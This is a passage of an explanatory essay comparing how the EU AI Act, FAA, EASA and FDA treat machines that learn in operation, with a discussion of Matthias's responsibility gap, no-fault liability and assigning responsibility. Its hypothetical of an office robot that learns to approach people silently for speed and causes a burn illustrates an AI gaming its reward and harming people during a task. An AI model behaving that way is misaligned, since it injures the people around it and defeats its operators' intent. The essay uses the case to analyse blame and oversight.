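The Act treats approval much as the FDA does. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the maker did not plan and that affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that its maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The main difference is that the FDA examines a device maker's plan, whereas makers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses on the EU's list.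 A maker may therefore be the only one who has approved the range within which its machine can change.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

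Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other bodily signs, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot in a European office may learn from the words "not now", but it would probably break the law if it learned from a scowl. The ban protects staff from surveillance, but it also removes some of the evidence a machine needs to tell whether it is bothering anyone, which makes it more important to ask people.

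Reviews under the Act concern health, safety and fundamental rights. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies must also assess how those systems could affect the rights of particular groups. This requirement is closer to acceptability than anything the FAA requires. If a machine always served cleaning staff last, assessors might consider whether it was discriminating, but they would not consider whether people wanted a greeting.

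The regimes compare as follows:

| | May a machine learn in operation? | Does anyone review acceptability? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | No established route to approval | Only where it affects safety or function |
| EASA | Issue 02 excludes it | Partly, as ethics and public confidence |
| FDA | Within a plan it approved beforehand | Only where it affects safety or effectiveness |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with planned changes exempt from reassessment | Partly, as fundamental rights |

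In all four, ordinary manners are left to the maker, the owner and the people who have to live with the machine.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the robot has learned to roll up silently behind people because silent deliveries are faster, although nobody programmed or told it to do so. It startles a man carrying coffee, and he burns his hand.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in such cases there may be nobody to blame. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves a passenger waiting upstairs. The argument goes:

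1. The maker and the owner cannot foresee what a learning machine will learn, and do not control it.
2. People deserve blame for harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled what caused it.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. So when learned behaviour does harm, nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that its usual ideas can't fill. He didn't conclude that makers should escape blame.

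The claim about foresight holds for the details of an incident but not for the kind of harm. Any engineer could predict that a robot rewarded for speed will find ways to save time that people dislike, since this has happened often enough, even though none could have predicted that this robot would startle this man on a particular day. We ordinarily blame people for carelessness if they could have foreseen the kind of harm. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement is to blame when someone falls into it, even if he couldn't have known who it would be.

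Makers and owners also have indirect control over what a robot learns. The maker doesn't choose each action, but it chooses the reward, the step size, the limits and whether the robot learns at all. The owner can switch the learning off. The most common reply to Matthias is therefore that people are responsible for choosing to deploy a learner. If they release a machine knowing that they can't predict what it will do, they have foreseen the most important risk. People are also still to blame if they choose not to monitor a machine, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did by giving it little more than replies of five to ten words.

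This reply covers most realistic cases and usually identifies a particular person. If the maker ignored logged complaints about silent arrivals, the maker is to blame for the burn. If the owner cancelled the monthly interviews to save money, much of the blame moves to the owner. Colleagues who jokingly praised the robot for creeping up on people would also deserve some blame, but not those who were just glad to get their parcels sooner. Their reactions taught the robot the same thing, but they did not know they were teaching it.

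But suppose the maker set sensible limits, tested every update, monitored the robot and acted on complaints, and the robot still learned something harmful that nobody had thought of. Deploying it was a reasonable risk, so blaming the maker for that decision seems unfair. Matthias is right that nobody is to blame in this case. But the problem may not be special to learning machines, because careful people also cause accidents with ladders and cars. The injured man needs somebody to pay for the harm, explain it and stop it happening again, though he may not need anybody to be at fault.

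The law can require compensation without finding anyone at fault. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning Robots and Human Responsibility*, answered Matthias partly by appealing to the old principle that those who profit from an activity should bear the damage it does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive follows this approach for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider any ability to keep learning after sale, and the directive's preamble states that a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The man with the burned hand could therefore claim against the maker without proving carelessness, though he would still have to show that the robot was defective. A colleague whom the robot merely humiliated in front of a client could not claim under the directive,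 which covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

Others respond to the gap by insisting that responsibility always stays with people. The TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises a paper in which Smith, Eder and Ives object to calling such systems "autonomous", even when their decision making evolves. They argue that people set a system's goals and limits, and that the word suggests the system could take the blame for a bad decision. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, develop and operate the system. The FAA likewise holds that AI "is not accountable for anything", and that its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else.

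This is sound as a rule about who must answer, but it doesn't refute Matthias. His argument requires only that the people concerned lacked foresight and control, and changing the vocabulary can't give them either. Such a rule can also be unfair if it picks the wrong person. Under EASA's guidance, a human user who works with an AI system under full oversight remains accountable for the operation. The FAA adds that pilots need a solid understanding of how their automation works and fails. A machine that keeps changing erodes that understanding, so the more it learns in use, the less reasonable it is to hold the user accountable and the more responsibility should move to whoever allowed it to learn. EASA said in 2024 that accountability for machines with full authority to decide would need specific consideration. Two years later, its conference paper still listed who remains responsible as a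 question for regulators to ask applicants.

Companies face a similar problem internally, because many people contribute to a learning machine and each can blame another. The EU has a code of practice that addresses this for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's technology directorate, DG CNECT, explains that these companies must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

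The code doesn't apply to parcel robots, but a robot company could borrow the idea. One manager would be responsible for the risk of bad manners and have the power to switch the learning off. Another team would monitor complaints, someone outside both would check their work, and the board would oversee all of them. People in the office, including the night cleaner, also need someone to contact, so the notice on the robot's side should name the person who approved the range of its behaviour. That person should have the authority to narrow the range the same day.
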